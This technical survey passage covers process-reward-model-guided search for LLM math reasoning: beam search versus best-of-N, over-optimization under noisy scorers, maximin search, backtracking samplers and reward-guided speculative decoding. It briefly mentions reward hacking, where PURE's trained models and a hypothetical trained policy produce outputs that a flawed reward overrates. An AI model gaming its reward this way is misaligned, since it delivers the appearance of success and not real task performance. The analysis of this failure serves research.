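Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, treat two simpler methods, best-of-N and greedy step selection, as the extremes of this algorithm when the number of candidates per step is fixed at $N$. In best-of-N, $w=N$ and $b=1$, so each prefix gets one continuation and the program discards nothing until the end. In greedy step selection, $w=1$ and $b=N$, so the program keeps only the highest-scoring candidate at each step.

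With a perfect scorer, pruning early can greatly increase the chance of finding a correct solution. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. About one complete solution in 1,000 is correct, so best-of-16 has a correct solution to choose from only 1.6% of the time. Beam search with 16 candidates per step almost always has a correct version of each step to keep. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this gives beam search a fundamental advantage over best-of-N.

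Real scorers make mistakes, and plain beam search can't undo them because it never returns to a discarded prefix. The next section covers backtracking methods, which can return to discarded prefixes.

### When more candidates hurt

Suppose one candidate prefix can still lead to a correct answer and has a true score of 1, while the others have already failed and have true scores of 0. Suppose also that the PRM adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score.

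| Failed prefixes | Average of their highest score | Chance that the good prefix ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 64 | 2.3 | 11% |

A typical failed prefix still scores about 0. But the good prefix has to beat the highest score that any failed prefix gets by chance, and that score is much higher among 64 failed prefixes than among four. Keeping more than one prefix reduces the risk of discarding the good one. With 16 failed prefixes, the good one is among the top four 59% of the time.

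The example is harsh because it adds only failed prefixes. If good prefixes are added in proportion, so that one candidate in five is always good, a larger pool helps. A good prefix ranks first 49% of the time with 1 good and 4 failed prefixes, as before, but 62% of the time with 4 and 16, and 73% with 16 and 64. A larger pool tends to have a higher top score, and a higher score is stronger evidence that a prefix is good. Under this kind of noise, a good prefix is only 1.6 times as likely as a failed one to score 1, but 12 times as likely to score 3.

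Extra candidates help if enough of them are good and a high score still indicates a good candidate. Sampling more continuations of the same prefix keeps the share of good ones about constant. Widening the beam may lower that share, because the added prefixes have lower scores, and if a prefix can no longer lead to a correct answer, none of its continuations can either.

The other condition fails when the PRM consistently overrates some kind of mistake. If one candidate in 100 contains such a mistake and always gets the top score, a pool of four candidates has a 4% chance of including one, and a pool of 64 has a 47% chance. This is the same kind of over-optimization as the reward hacking in PURE.

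Small risks also add up over a long solution. If each step has a 5% chance of losing every good prefix, the search loses them all in 40% of ten-step solutions and 79% of thirty-step ones. Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of this for greedy selection and extend it to beam search, which loses every good prefix only when several failed prefixes outrank all the good ones at the same step.

### A formula for the widest useful beam

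In March 2026, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turned the lucky-failure argument into a limit on beam width. They assume that exactly one of $n$ candidates is correct, that its true quality exceeds the others' by $\Delta$, and that the scorer's noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The best failed score then exceeds its true value by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives the largest useful pool:

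$$\hat n = 1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In Dalal and colleagues' version of beam search, each of $k$ prefixes gets $k$ continuations, so $n=k^2$ and the widest useful beam is $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down. If the noise is as large as the gap, that width is 1, which means no search. Halving the noise raises the width to 2, and cutting the noise to a third of its original level raises it to 9. They therefore recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam.

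They describe the limit as a conservative lower bound, and it is very conservative because it assumes one correct candidate however large the pool is. The approximation also overestimates how high the best score in a small pool gets by chance, giving 1.7 instead of 1.0 for four failed prefixes. Passing the limit also doesn't make search worse than no search. In the example with 16 failed prefixes, the good prefix ranks first 25% of the time, while a random choice would find it 6% of the time.

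To test the theory, the team ran beam search with three models on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The two scorers were the Math-Shepherd PRM and perplexity, which favours text to which the model itself assigns high probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
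| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The formula explains only part of the clear contrast between the scorers. Independent noise can at worst make the choice random, which would leave accuracy at its width-1 level. If the declines for Llama and Mistral are real, ranking by perplexity must systematically place some wrong steps above correct ones, perhaps because the wrong steps are fluent. The standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points, so the declines could also be partly chance.

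The PRM results don't show where the limit is either. Accuracy was highest at width 4 for all three models, and the team tested nothing wider because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a GPU. They did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, so they inferred each scorer's limit from the same results it was supposed to predict. Width 1 here is a single sampled solution, so the experiment shows only that PRM-guided search beats no search, which is an easier test than beating best-of-N.

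The paper suggests two easy checks for anyone setting a beam width. One is to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems, and the other is to measure the gap between the top two scores. When perplexity guided Mistral's search on biology questions, the gap was under 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 choices. In one of them, a wrong path beat the right one by 0.009.

### Tree search against best-of-N

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM on 23 mathematics benchmarks.

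| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (best-of-8 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by last step's score | 72.7 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4 | 1.0 |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 2.3 |
| Beam search, width 4, 6 continuations each | 71.8–71.9 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 10.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0–48.1 | 8.0–8.3 |

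Beam search was not significantly worse than best-of-8, but it generated about 2.5 times as many tokens for no gain. Greedy selection was significantly worse, by about a point, and raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling versions of a step until a higher PRM score seems unlikely. This method, which optimises each step's score more strongly than any of the others, also did significantly worse than best-of-8.

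Only best-first search performed very badly. It always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, however short, so it often switched between prefixes without completing any, and it produced a finished solution only 53% to 57% of the time. Monte Carlo tree search instead completes a solution from each new prefix and relies only on the scores of finished solutions, which makes it robust but very compute-intensive.

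The averages don't show the large differences between benchmarks. One version of beam search solved 9 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for best-of-8. On a set of multiple-choice questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, the same version scored 63.8%, compared with 75.8% for best-of-8.

Cinquin and colleagues blame the scores the PRM gives to unfinished solutions. The correlation between the score and whether the answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since even the best possible forecast is less certain early in a solution than late. Also, the PRM was built to judge whether steps are correct, whereas beam search needs an estimate of each prefix's value.

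The study covers one model and one PRM, and the PRM did better on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of its training problems, than on other datasets. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports more favourable results. On three mathematics datasets, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with PRM-based search was about as accurate as a 32-billion-weight one. But the comparison is with a bigger model, so it doesn't show whether best-of-N would have done as well as search.

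### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan, writing in August 2026, keep the PRM and change the rule for choosing prefixes. Ordinary beam search often fills its beam with near-copies of one idea. If the PRM overrates that idea, every prefix in the beam is bad at once. Their method, maximin search, chooses the set $S$ of $m$ prefixes that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i\;-\;B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}K_{ij}}$$

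Here $s_i$ is the PRM's score for prefix $i$, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of prefixes $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, computed from the PRM's internal representations of them. The number $B$ sets how much to distrust the scores. When $B=0$, the rule is ordinary beam search.

Suppose we want to keep two of three prefixes, with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The top two are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.10 to each. With $B=0.3$, the top two have a combined value of $1.78-0.3\sqrt{3.9}=1.19$. The first and third have a combined value of $1.70-0.3\sqrt{2.2}=1.26$, so maximin keeps those. If the third had scored 0.70, maximin would have kept the near-copies.

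The square root comes from assuming that the PRM makes similar errors on similar prefixes. More exactly, the error is assumed to be a smooth function of a prefix's position in the PRM's representation space, and $B$ limits how large and how uneven that function can be. Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty then equals the largest possible total error over the chosen set. Maximin therefore picks the set with the highest guaranteed total score, which explains its name.

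This smoothness assumption differs from the independent noise that Joo and Klabjan assume in their analysis of why search fails. If errors were purely independent, a prefix's similarity to its neighbours could not be used to estimate its error. They treat the independent and shared errors as separate parts of the total error, and the penalty protects against the shared part. The smoothness assumption is plausible for two wordings of the same plan, but less so for "45 left" and "55 left", which are almost identical as text although only one is right.

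The guarantee also requires a correct value of $B$, which nobody knows without the true scores. The method instead estimates $B$ from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution. On 100 problems, this estimate gave 79% accuracy, while fixed values of $B$ gave 71% to 78%.

The main experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. All methods handled the same number of candidates, either 16 or 64. Both kinds of beam search sampled four continuations per prefix.

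| Model and number of candidates | Benchmark | Best-of-N | Ordinary PRM beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | MATH-500 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, 64 | MATH-500 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Phi, 16 | MATH-500 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Phi, 64 | MATH-500 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
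| | AIME 2024 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17% to 35% for maximin over ordinary PRM-guided search. Gains on AIME, where scores are very low, dominate these averages. For example, Phi's score there doubles from 4.4% to 8.9% with about four more correct answers in 90 attempts. The reported range also doesn't match the paper's own results, in which the relative gains average 28% and 3% for Qwen with 16 and 64 candidates, and 26% and 9% for Phi. On GSM8K and MATH-500, where the scores are more reliable, maximin leads by an average of 1.9 percentage points.

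Maximin was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties with best-of-N. Both losses were with Phi. On GSM8K with 64 candidates, ordinary PRM beam search scored 91.4% and maximin scored 91.2%. On the 2025 AIME with 16 candidates, maximin scored 2.2%, while a beam search that used no PRM and kept the text to which Phi assigned the highest probability scored 6.7%, a difference of one or two problems out of 30.

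Maximin never scored below best-of-N with the same number of candidates, and on GSM8K and MATH-500 it led by an average of 1.6 points. Its prefix selection added less than 0.3% to the running time of ordinary beam search with 16 candidates. Both models are weak by current standards, though, and Joo and Klabjan picked them partly because they produce many failed prefixes, which is where a better selection rule can help most.

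### Better scorers

Maximin takes the PRM's errors as given. Other researchers reply that search needs a PRM designed to compare unfinished solutions. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, proposed conditional reward modeling, in which the model predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to go irrecoverably wrong. The score of a prefix is the probability that nothing has gone wrong yet:

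$$S_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k)$$

If the first three pencil steps have $h$ values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, the scores are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.05. Training raises the last score for solutions with right answers, lowers it for the others, and also rewards the model for locating the first error. A score of 0.6 should therefore mean the same thing for any two prefixes, which matters when beam search ranks solutions that share only the problem statement.

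The next table shows beam search accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test set as the number of samples grows. IPRM is a scorer that learns step scores from final outcomes alone.

| Model | Scorer | 4 samples | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IPRM | 49.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| | Ordinary PRM | 52.1 | 55.7 | 59.9 | 60.1 |
| | Conditional reward modeling | 56.1 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
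| Llama-3.1-8B | IPRM | 37.1 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| | Ordinary PRM | 37.9 | 39.7 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| | Conditional reward modeling | 40.2 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 41.0 |

The IPRM rows show the point at which more samples start to lower the score, which Dalal and colleagues could not reach with their PRM. On Llama, the score fell by 4.6 points between 8 and 100 samples. With conditional reward modeling, scores kept rising on Qwen but fell by a point on Llama after 20 samples, so a better scorer seems to delay the decline but not always prevent it.

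A drawback of this formula is that $S_t$ can only fall. If the model writes "55 left" and then corrects itself, the score stays at 0.05 or lower, and beam search may discard a solution that is back on track. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) adds a way to recover. At each step the scorer predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, that a valid prefix becomes invalid, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that an invalid one becomes valid again. The score is the probability $p_t$ that the prefix is currently valid:

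$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose $p_3=0.05$ after "55 left", and the next step is "Wait, 120 − 75 is 45", with $\alpha_4=0.02$ and $\beta_4=0.9$. The score returns to 0.90. Training uses human step labels where they exist and, for other solutions, whether the final answer is right. Because each score depends on the one before, the final answer also provides a training signal for earlier steps.

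The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy on the same 500 MATH problems. A single sample from this model was correct 65.8% of the time. Beam search kept four prefixes and sampled 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. The last column averages best-of-$N$ accuracy over five values of $N$ from 8 to 128.

| Scorer | Beam, 4 each | Beam, 8 each | Beam, 12 each | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on step labels | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 76.0 |
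| Conditional reward modeling, adapted | 68.5 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 78.6 |
| PRM trained on step and answer labels | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen team's PRM | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 79.9 |
| Reasoning state propagation | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 |

The first row is the clearest case of search doing harm. The PRM trained on step labels was useful for choosing among finished solutions, but beam search guided by it did worse than a single unguided sample. Adding answer labels recovered most of the loss, which is consistent with the view that predicting whether a partial solution will succeed matters more for search than judging whether its steps are correct. Reasoning state propagation was the only scorer in the table whose accuracy rose with every increase in the number of candidates. Removing the repair probability lowered its average over this test set and a Gaokao test set by 3.3 points.

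Conditional reward modeling does much worse here than its own paper would suggest, but the rival team tested a version it had adapted and retrained, so the gap is weak evidence about the original.

These results support the reply that better scorers fix the problem, since additional search helps again when the scorer is good enough. They support choosing beam search over best-of-N much less strongly. Four of the five scorers did better at choosing among finished solutions than at guiding the search. The fifth reached 79.8% when guiding the search with 48 candidates at every step, almost exactly what the Qwen team's PRM averaged with best-of-N.

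## Sampling with backtracking when step scores are wrong

Beam search looks for the solution with the highest score, so it tends to select solutions that the PRM overrates. Guided decoding can instead aim to sample solutions in the right proportions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) takes this approach and proposes a sampler that can delete steps it has already written.

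### The target distribution

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model, the language model before any guidance or further training, writes solution $y$ to a given problem. Let $w(y)$ be a weight that is larger for better solutions. The target is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,w(y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the weight is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target is what remains of the base model's output after removing every solution with a wrong answer. A program could sample from it by drawing complete solutions until one is correct, but this takes about a million draws if only one in a million is correct.

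Step values make this much cheaper. Let $V(h)$ be the average weight of the solutions the base model writes from prefix $h$. With weights of 0 and 1, this is the probability of reaching a right answer. The target's probability for the next step $s$ is

$$\pi^*(s\mid h)=\frac{\pi_0(s\mid h)\,V(hs)}{V(h)}$$

where $hs$ is the prefix after adding the step. Suppose the base model writes step A with probability 0.8 and step B with probability 0.2, and reaches a right answer 10% of the time after A and 60% of the time after B. Of 100 solutions, 8 start with A and are correct, and 12 start with B and are correct. So 40% of the correct solutions start with A and 60% with B. The formula gives the same result, because the products are 0.08 and 0.12 and their sum, 0.20, is the value of the prefix.

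Greedy selection would always choose B. The sampler keeps both approaches, and with exact values this does not reduce accuracy, because it never enters a prefix whose value is zero.

### Beam search can fail with exact values

When answers are simply right or wrong, beam search with exact values also always succeeds, provided its candidates include every possible next step. This guarantee no longer holds when answers can earn partial rewards. Suppose one approach to a programming task always passes half of the tests, while another passes all of them 30% of the time and otherwise none. Their values are 0.5 and 0.3, so greedy selection takes the first and passes half the tests. A wider beam may not help, because variants of the first approach can fill it. If the base model tries the two approaches equally often, the target gives the second a 37.5% chance, and once that approach is chosen, sampling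 with exact values leads to a program that passes every test.

Rohatgi and colleagues construct an extreme case. When solutions have 20 binary digits, any solution that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512, and a solution that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0 and nothing otherwise. For the first ten digits, prefixes that start with 1 have twice the value of those that start with 0. Beam search with a width of 512 or less therefore discards every prefix that starts with 0 and finishes with a reward of 1/512, while a sample from the target earns the full reward a third of the time. The width that beam search needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search does better than sampling on other problems.

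### The same target in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

With the weight $w(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the same quantity becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

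The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

If the base model is right 20% of the time and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the best policy is right 40% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.98% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. In the example with steps A and B, this policy starts with A 70% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 40% at $\beta=0.1$. As the penalty weakens, the target distribution approaches the one that contains only right answers.

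Training and guidance can therefore have the same target distribution. Training approximates it in the weights for all problems, while guidance does so with extra computation for each query. The equivalence assumes that both use the same base model, reward and $\beta$, that the network can represent the target, and that training finds the optimum.

In practice, training usually stops earlier. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from the base model. Training also minimizes a reverse KL divergence from the target, so a network that can't match the target may drop some kinds of correct solution, as in distillation. Guidance relies on estimated values. For this target, it needs the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over continuations, but many PRMs instead estimate the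 probability of success or judge whether a step is correct.

Errors in the reward also carry over to the shared target. Suppose the base model writes a useless reply one time in a million, and the PRM gives it a reward 1 point higher than any real solution. At $\beta=0.05$, that extra point multiplies the reply's weight relative to real solutions by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the reply makes up nearly all of the target. Training can lead a model to produce such replies, as it did with PURE's models, while guidance will rarely sample them.

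### How small errors compound

The simplest sampler applies the step formula with estimated values and never backtracks. With exact values, the value in each step's numerator cancels with the next step's denominator, leaving only the final weight. Estimates generally don't cancel, and the leftover errors multiply across steps.

In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, each step is the letter a, b or c, the base model picks all three equally often, and a solution is correct if it contains no c. The scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the sampler picks a 1.1 times as often as b at each step. A solution made only of a's is then 6.7 times as likely as one made only of b's after 20 steps, and 117 times as likely after 50, although the two should be equally likely.

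These figures apply only if every error is in the same direction. If each 10% error were equally likely to be up or down, the typical factor after 50 steps would be only about 2. The sampler's solutions are all still correct, so the errors in this example reduce variety but not accuracy.

A scorer that reacts one step late does more damage. In the pencil problem, it gives "45 left" and "55 left" the same score, and the score drops only after the model has divided 55 by 5. Since all candidates for the next step get the same score, guidance has no effect and the sampler behaves like the base model. The late score still contains useful information, but a sampler that only moves forward can't use it.

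Errors don't compound if the scores are consistent, meaning that each prefix's score equals the average score of its continuations under the base model. Such scores are the exact values for a slightly different reward. Most PRMs score each prefix separately, so their scores aren't guaranteed to be consistent.

### A walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues call their method VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them. If $\hat V$ is the estimated value, the sampler at prefix $h$ gives each possible move a weight and picks a move in proportion:

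- Deleting the latest step has weight $\hat V(h)$.
- Adding step $s$ has weight $\pi_0(s\mid h)\,\hat V(hs)$.

With the values for A and B, going back has weight 0.20, adding A has weight 0.08 and adding B has weight 0.12. The sampler therefore goes back 50% of the time, adds A 20% and adds B 30%. With exact values, the sampler is equally likely to go back or forward, except at the start, where it can only go forward, and at a finished solution, where it can only go back.

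Now suppose a late-reacting PRM gives "55 left" a score of 0.90 and its continuations an average of 0.05. Going back has weight 0.90 and going forward has weight 0.05, so the sampler deletes the mistake about 95% of the time. It may write "55 left" again, but it will probably delete it again soon.

In the long run, the walk moves from a prefix to its extension as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to $\pi_0(hs)\,\hat V(hs)$. A finished solution $y$ connects only to the prefix before it, so the walk visits $y$ in proportion to $\pi_0(y)\,\hat V(y)$. These are the target proportions if the scores of finished solutions are exact. Errors in the earlier scores change how long the walk takes, but not the long-run proportions of finished solutions.

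The main guarantee requires exact scores for finished solutions and scores within a factor $\kappa$ of the true value for unfinished ones. For solutions of $H$ steps, the number of moves needed grows in proportion to $\kappa^4H^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Scores that are off by up to a factor of two therefore raise the bound by a factor of 16. The walk may stop at an unfinished solution and need a restart, which raises the total to about $H^3$. Making the walk stay longer at finished solutions brings the total back to $H^2$. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the argument to models that fill in text in any order.

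The square arises because the walk has no forward drift. A walk that goes back half the time needs about 2,500 moves to get 50 steps away. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, prove that no method can do much better in general. $H$ queries are enough when the values are exact, but if they are known only to within a constant factor, any accurate sampler needs close to $H^2$ queries in the worst case. This answers a question Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010. Fewer queries are enough if the target distribution belongs to a known family that is sufficiently small. The paper uses this case as a simple model of test-time training, which updates a language model's weights while it works on a problem.

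Exact scores for finished solutions are realistic when a program can run tests or check a proof, but usually not for a mathematics problem with an unknown answer. If a PRM also scores the finished solutions, its errors in those scores remain in the output, although they don't grow with length. For this case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that requires the errors to be moderate only on average over the target. Under this condition, VGB gives most of the target's typical solutions a reasonable chance of appearing, but the bound on the number of moves grows as $H^5$.

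### What the experiments found

The tasks were much shorter and simpler than mathematical reasoning problems. In the main task, a small model trained from scratch had to complete strings of nested brackets, and each token counted as one step. The table shows 3,000 completions of a single prompt on which the base model did badly. No method could check the finished strings, so all relied on a trained scorer.

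| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step formula, no backtracking | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Greedy, 8 candidates per token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Backtracking raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.2% with the same scorer. Greedy selection was more accurate still and needed about a third as many steps, but produced only 18 different correct strings. Someone who wants one correct answer would choose greedy selection over plain VGB here. The momentum version, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, was nearly as accurate as greedy selection and used fewer steps, so it looks like the best compromise.

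Another test compared the methods on 12 difficult prompts and allowed them to check finished strings. VGB's error in where it placed opening brackets averaged 0.25, compared with 0.39 for sampling without backtracking. Drawing complete strings until one is correct matches the target exactly, but it took an average of 604 steps, compared with 416 for VGB. That is a small saving for such a complicated method, though it should grow with string length. The momentum version was no closer to the target than sampling without backtracking.

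When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better than sampling without backtracking did. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and on the number of different tests. All these runs stopped at the first finished solution. The guarantee doesn't cover stopping this way, and it can bias the output.

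*Sampling for Quality* (2026) tests a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a method that keeps several partial solutions and revises the low-scoring ones. On 82 programming tasks, the method's accuracy kept rising with more computation after best-of-N had levelled off.

### Accurate sampling and correct answers

VGB makes one move at a time, which is slow on hardware built for parallel work. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies particle filtering, which extends many prefixes at once. After each step, particle filtering copies prefixes at random, favouring those whose scores rose most, and the others tend to disappear. The paper proves a stronger guarantee than VGB's, with running time proportional to $H$ if there are enough processors. The number of prefixes still has to grow with length when the scores are imperfect, and some growth is unavoidable for any method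 of this type that doesn't look ahead.

They also compared particle filtering with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using a small Qwen2.5 model, 32 prefixes or samples, and 100 trials per problem. Particle filtering was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. But when they made the PRM's scores sharper or flatter on ten problems, settings that matched the target distribution less closely often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong prefixes but also lose some kinds of correct solution, which distorts the distribution but can still raise accuracy because the model needs to find only one right answer.

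*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) analyses that simpler goal, assuming that the program is given the expected number of steps remaining from each prefix. The best method then keeps one prefix, samples next steps from it, and moves forward only when a sample lowers that number. If each of 20 steps has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, this method takes 40 samples on average, while starting over after every dead end takes about a million attempts.

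In the better of two runs, a version of the method for estimated values solved 81% of puzzles in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. An earlier tree search solved 74% and used about a quarter more tokens.

### What backtracking cannot repair

Suppose a PRM gives the wrong step 25 × 3 = 85 the same score as 25 × 3 = 75, and scores every later prefix and the finished solution as if the step were correct. Nothing then makes the sampler backtrack more often after 85, so the mistake is as common in its output, relative to the correct step, as in the base model's. If the PRM scores the mistake higher than the correct step, the mistake becomes more common. Longer sampling only brings the output closer to the distribution defined by these wrong scores.

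An exact check at the end would remove these solutions, but the sampler would have to delete every step back to the 85 before it could succeed, and it tends to add steps instead because the scores are misleadingly high. Scores that are too low can be worse, because if the PRM gives a necessary step a score of zero, the sampler never adds it.

Scoring the same prefix again helps only with random noise, so it doesn't help when a PRM always returns the same score for the same text. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that their approach remains efficient if each new evaluation has independent noise, because the program can average several scores. Small errors chosen to mislead can defeat any efficient method in their setting. An error of 2% is enough to hide the difference between 100 remaining steps and 99.

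The scores themselves can also drift. In the example with a, b and c, every score was within 10% of the truth, and only the forward sampler multiplied the errors. But if each score is 10% higher than the average of the scores that follow it, the scores can be wrong by a factor of 117 over 50 steps. VGB's bound on the number of moves then grows by a factor of 117⁴, or about 190 million. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) shows that avoiding exponential computation requires this inconsistency to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/H$. Over 50 steps, an inconsistency of 2% per step compounds to a factor of only 2.7.

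Standard accuracy figures for a PRM don't show whether its scores can guide a search. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a problem with a single correct string of binary digits and a scorer that returns zero for the first half of the string and exact values after that. For 100 digits, the scorer is never off by more than 10⁻¹⁵, because the true values it replaces with zero are so small. But it gives no guidance until the search has guessed the first 50 digits, out of about 10¹⁵ possibilities. They also show that scores can be accurate on average over the base model's solutions but useless on the rare prefixes that lead to correct ones. PRMs often learn from the base model's solutions, which contain few such prefixes.

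Finally, the target distribution only reweights what the base model writes, so if the base model almost never writes a necessary step, that step would have to come from another model.

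## Switching between a small and a large model at each step

In step-level speculative decoding, a small model writes most of the solution, a larger model writes selected steps, and neither model's weights change. The larger model's steps become part of the solution, so if it replaces "55 left" with "45 left", the small model goes on to divide 45 by 5. The counterpart during training is distillation with methods such as SOPD, in which a teacher writes steps only for the student to train on.

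The name comes from ordinary speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model without changing what it writes. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one. If a drafted token has probability $q$ under the small model and $p$ under the large model, the program accepts it with probability $\min(1,p/q)$. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the large model than under the small one.

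Suppose that after the first pencil step, the small model multiplies 25 by 3 with probability 0.8 and divides 120 by 5 with probability 0.2, while the large model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we treat each choice as one token, the program accepts the multiplication with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. It therefore replaces a multiplication with the division in 30% of all drafts, so the division appears 20% + 30% = 50% of the time, as often as in the large model's own output. *JetSpec++* (2026) describes this procedure as lossless, and *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) notes that distillation offers no such guarantee. But in 30% of cases the program discards a correct step because the large model might have produced a different correct step.

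### Reward-guided speculative decoding

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, gave up this guarantee. Their method, RSD, works as follows:

1. The small model drafts a step, up to the next blank line.
2. A PRM scores the draft from 0 to 1.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, the program keeps the draft. Otherwise it discards the draft, and the large model writes the step from the same prefix.
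4. The small model drafts the next step, and the cycle repeats until the solution is finished.

Suppose the small model writes "45 left" 60% of the time and "55 left" 40% of the time, the large model gets this step right 99% of the time, and the PRM rejects every 55 and accepts every 45. RSD then writes 45 with probability $0.6+0.4\times0.99=0.996$. It makes fewer mistakes than the large model alone, because an error occurs only when the PRM rejects the draft and the large model then gets the step wrong. This advantage depends on the PRM's accuracy. If the PRM accepted one in ten wrong drafts, the error rate would rise from 0.4% to 4.4%, above the large model's 1%.

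### Why use a threshold

Suppose the operator allows the program to refer at most a fixed share of drafts to the large model. Let $r(s)$ be the score of draft $s$, and let $R$ be the average score of the large model's steps from the same prefix. If the program keeps draft $s$ with probability $\omega(s)$, the expected score of the next step is

$$R+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{small model}}\big[\omega(s)\,(r(s)-R)\big]$$

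Keeping a draft therefore changes the expected score by $r(s)-R$. A limited number of referrals is best used on the lowest-scoring drafts, which means referring drafts that score below a threshold. Liao and colleagues prove this, but they set the threshold as high as the limit on referrals allows. It should not go above $R$, even if some referrals go unused, because referring a draft that scores above $R$ replaces it with a step that scores worse on average.

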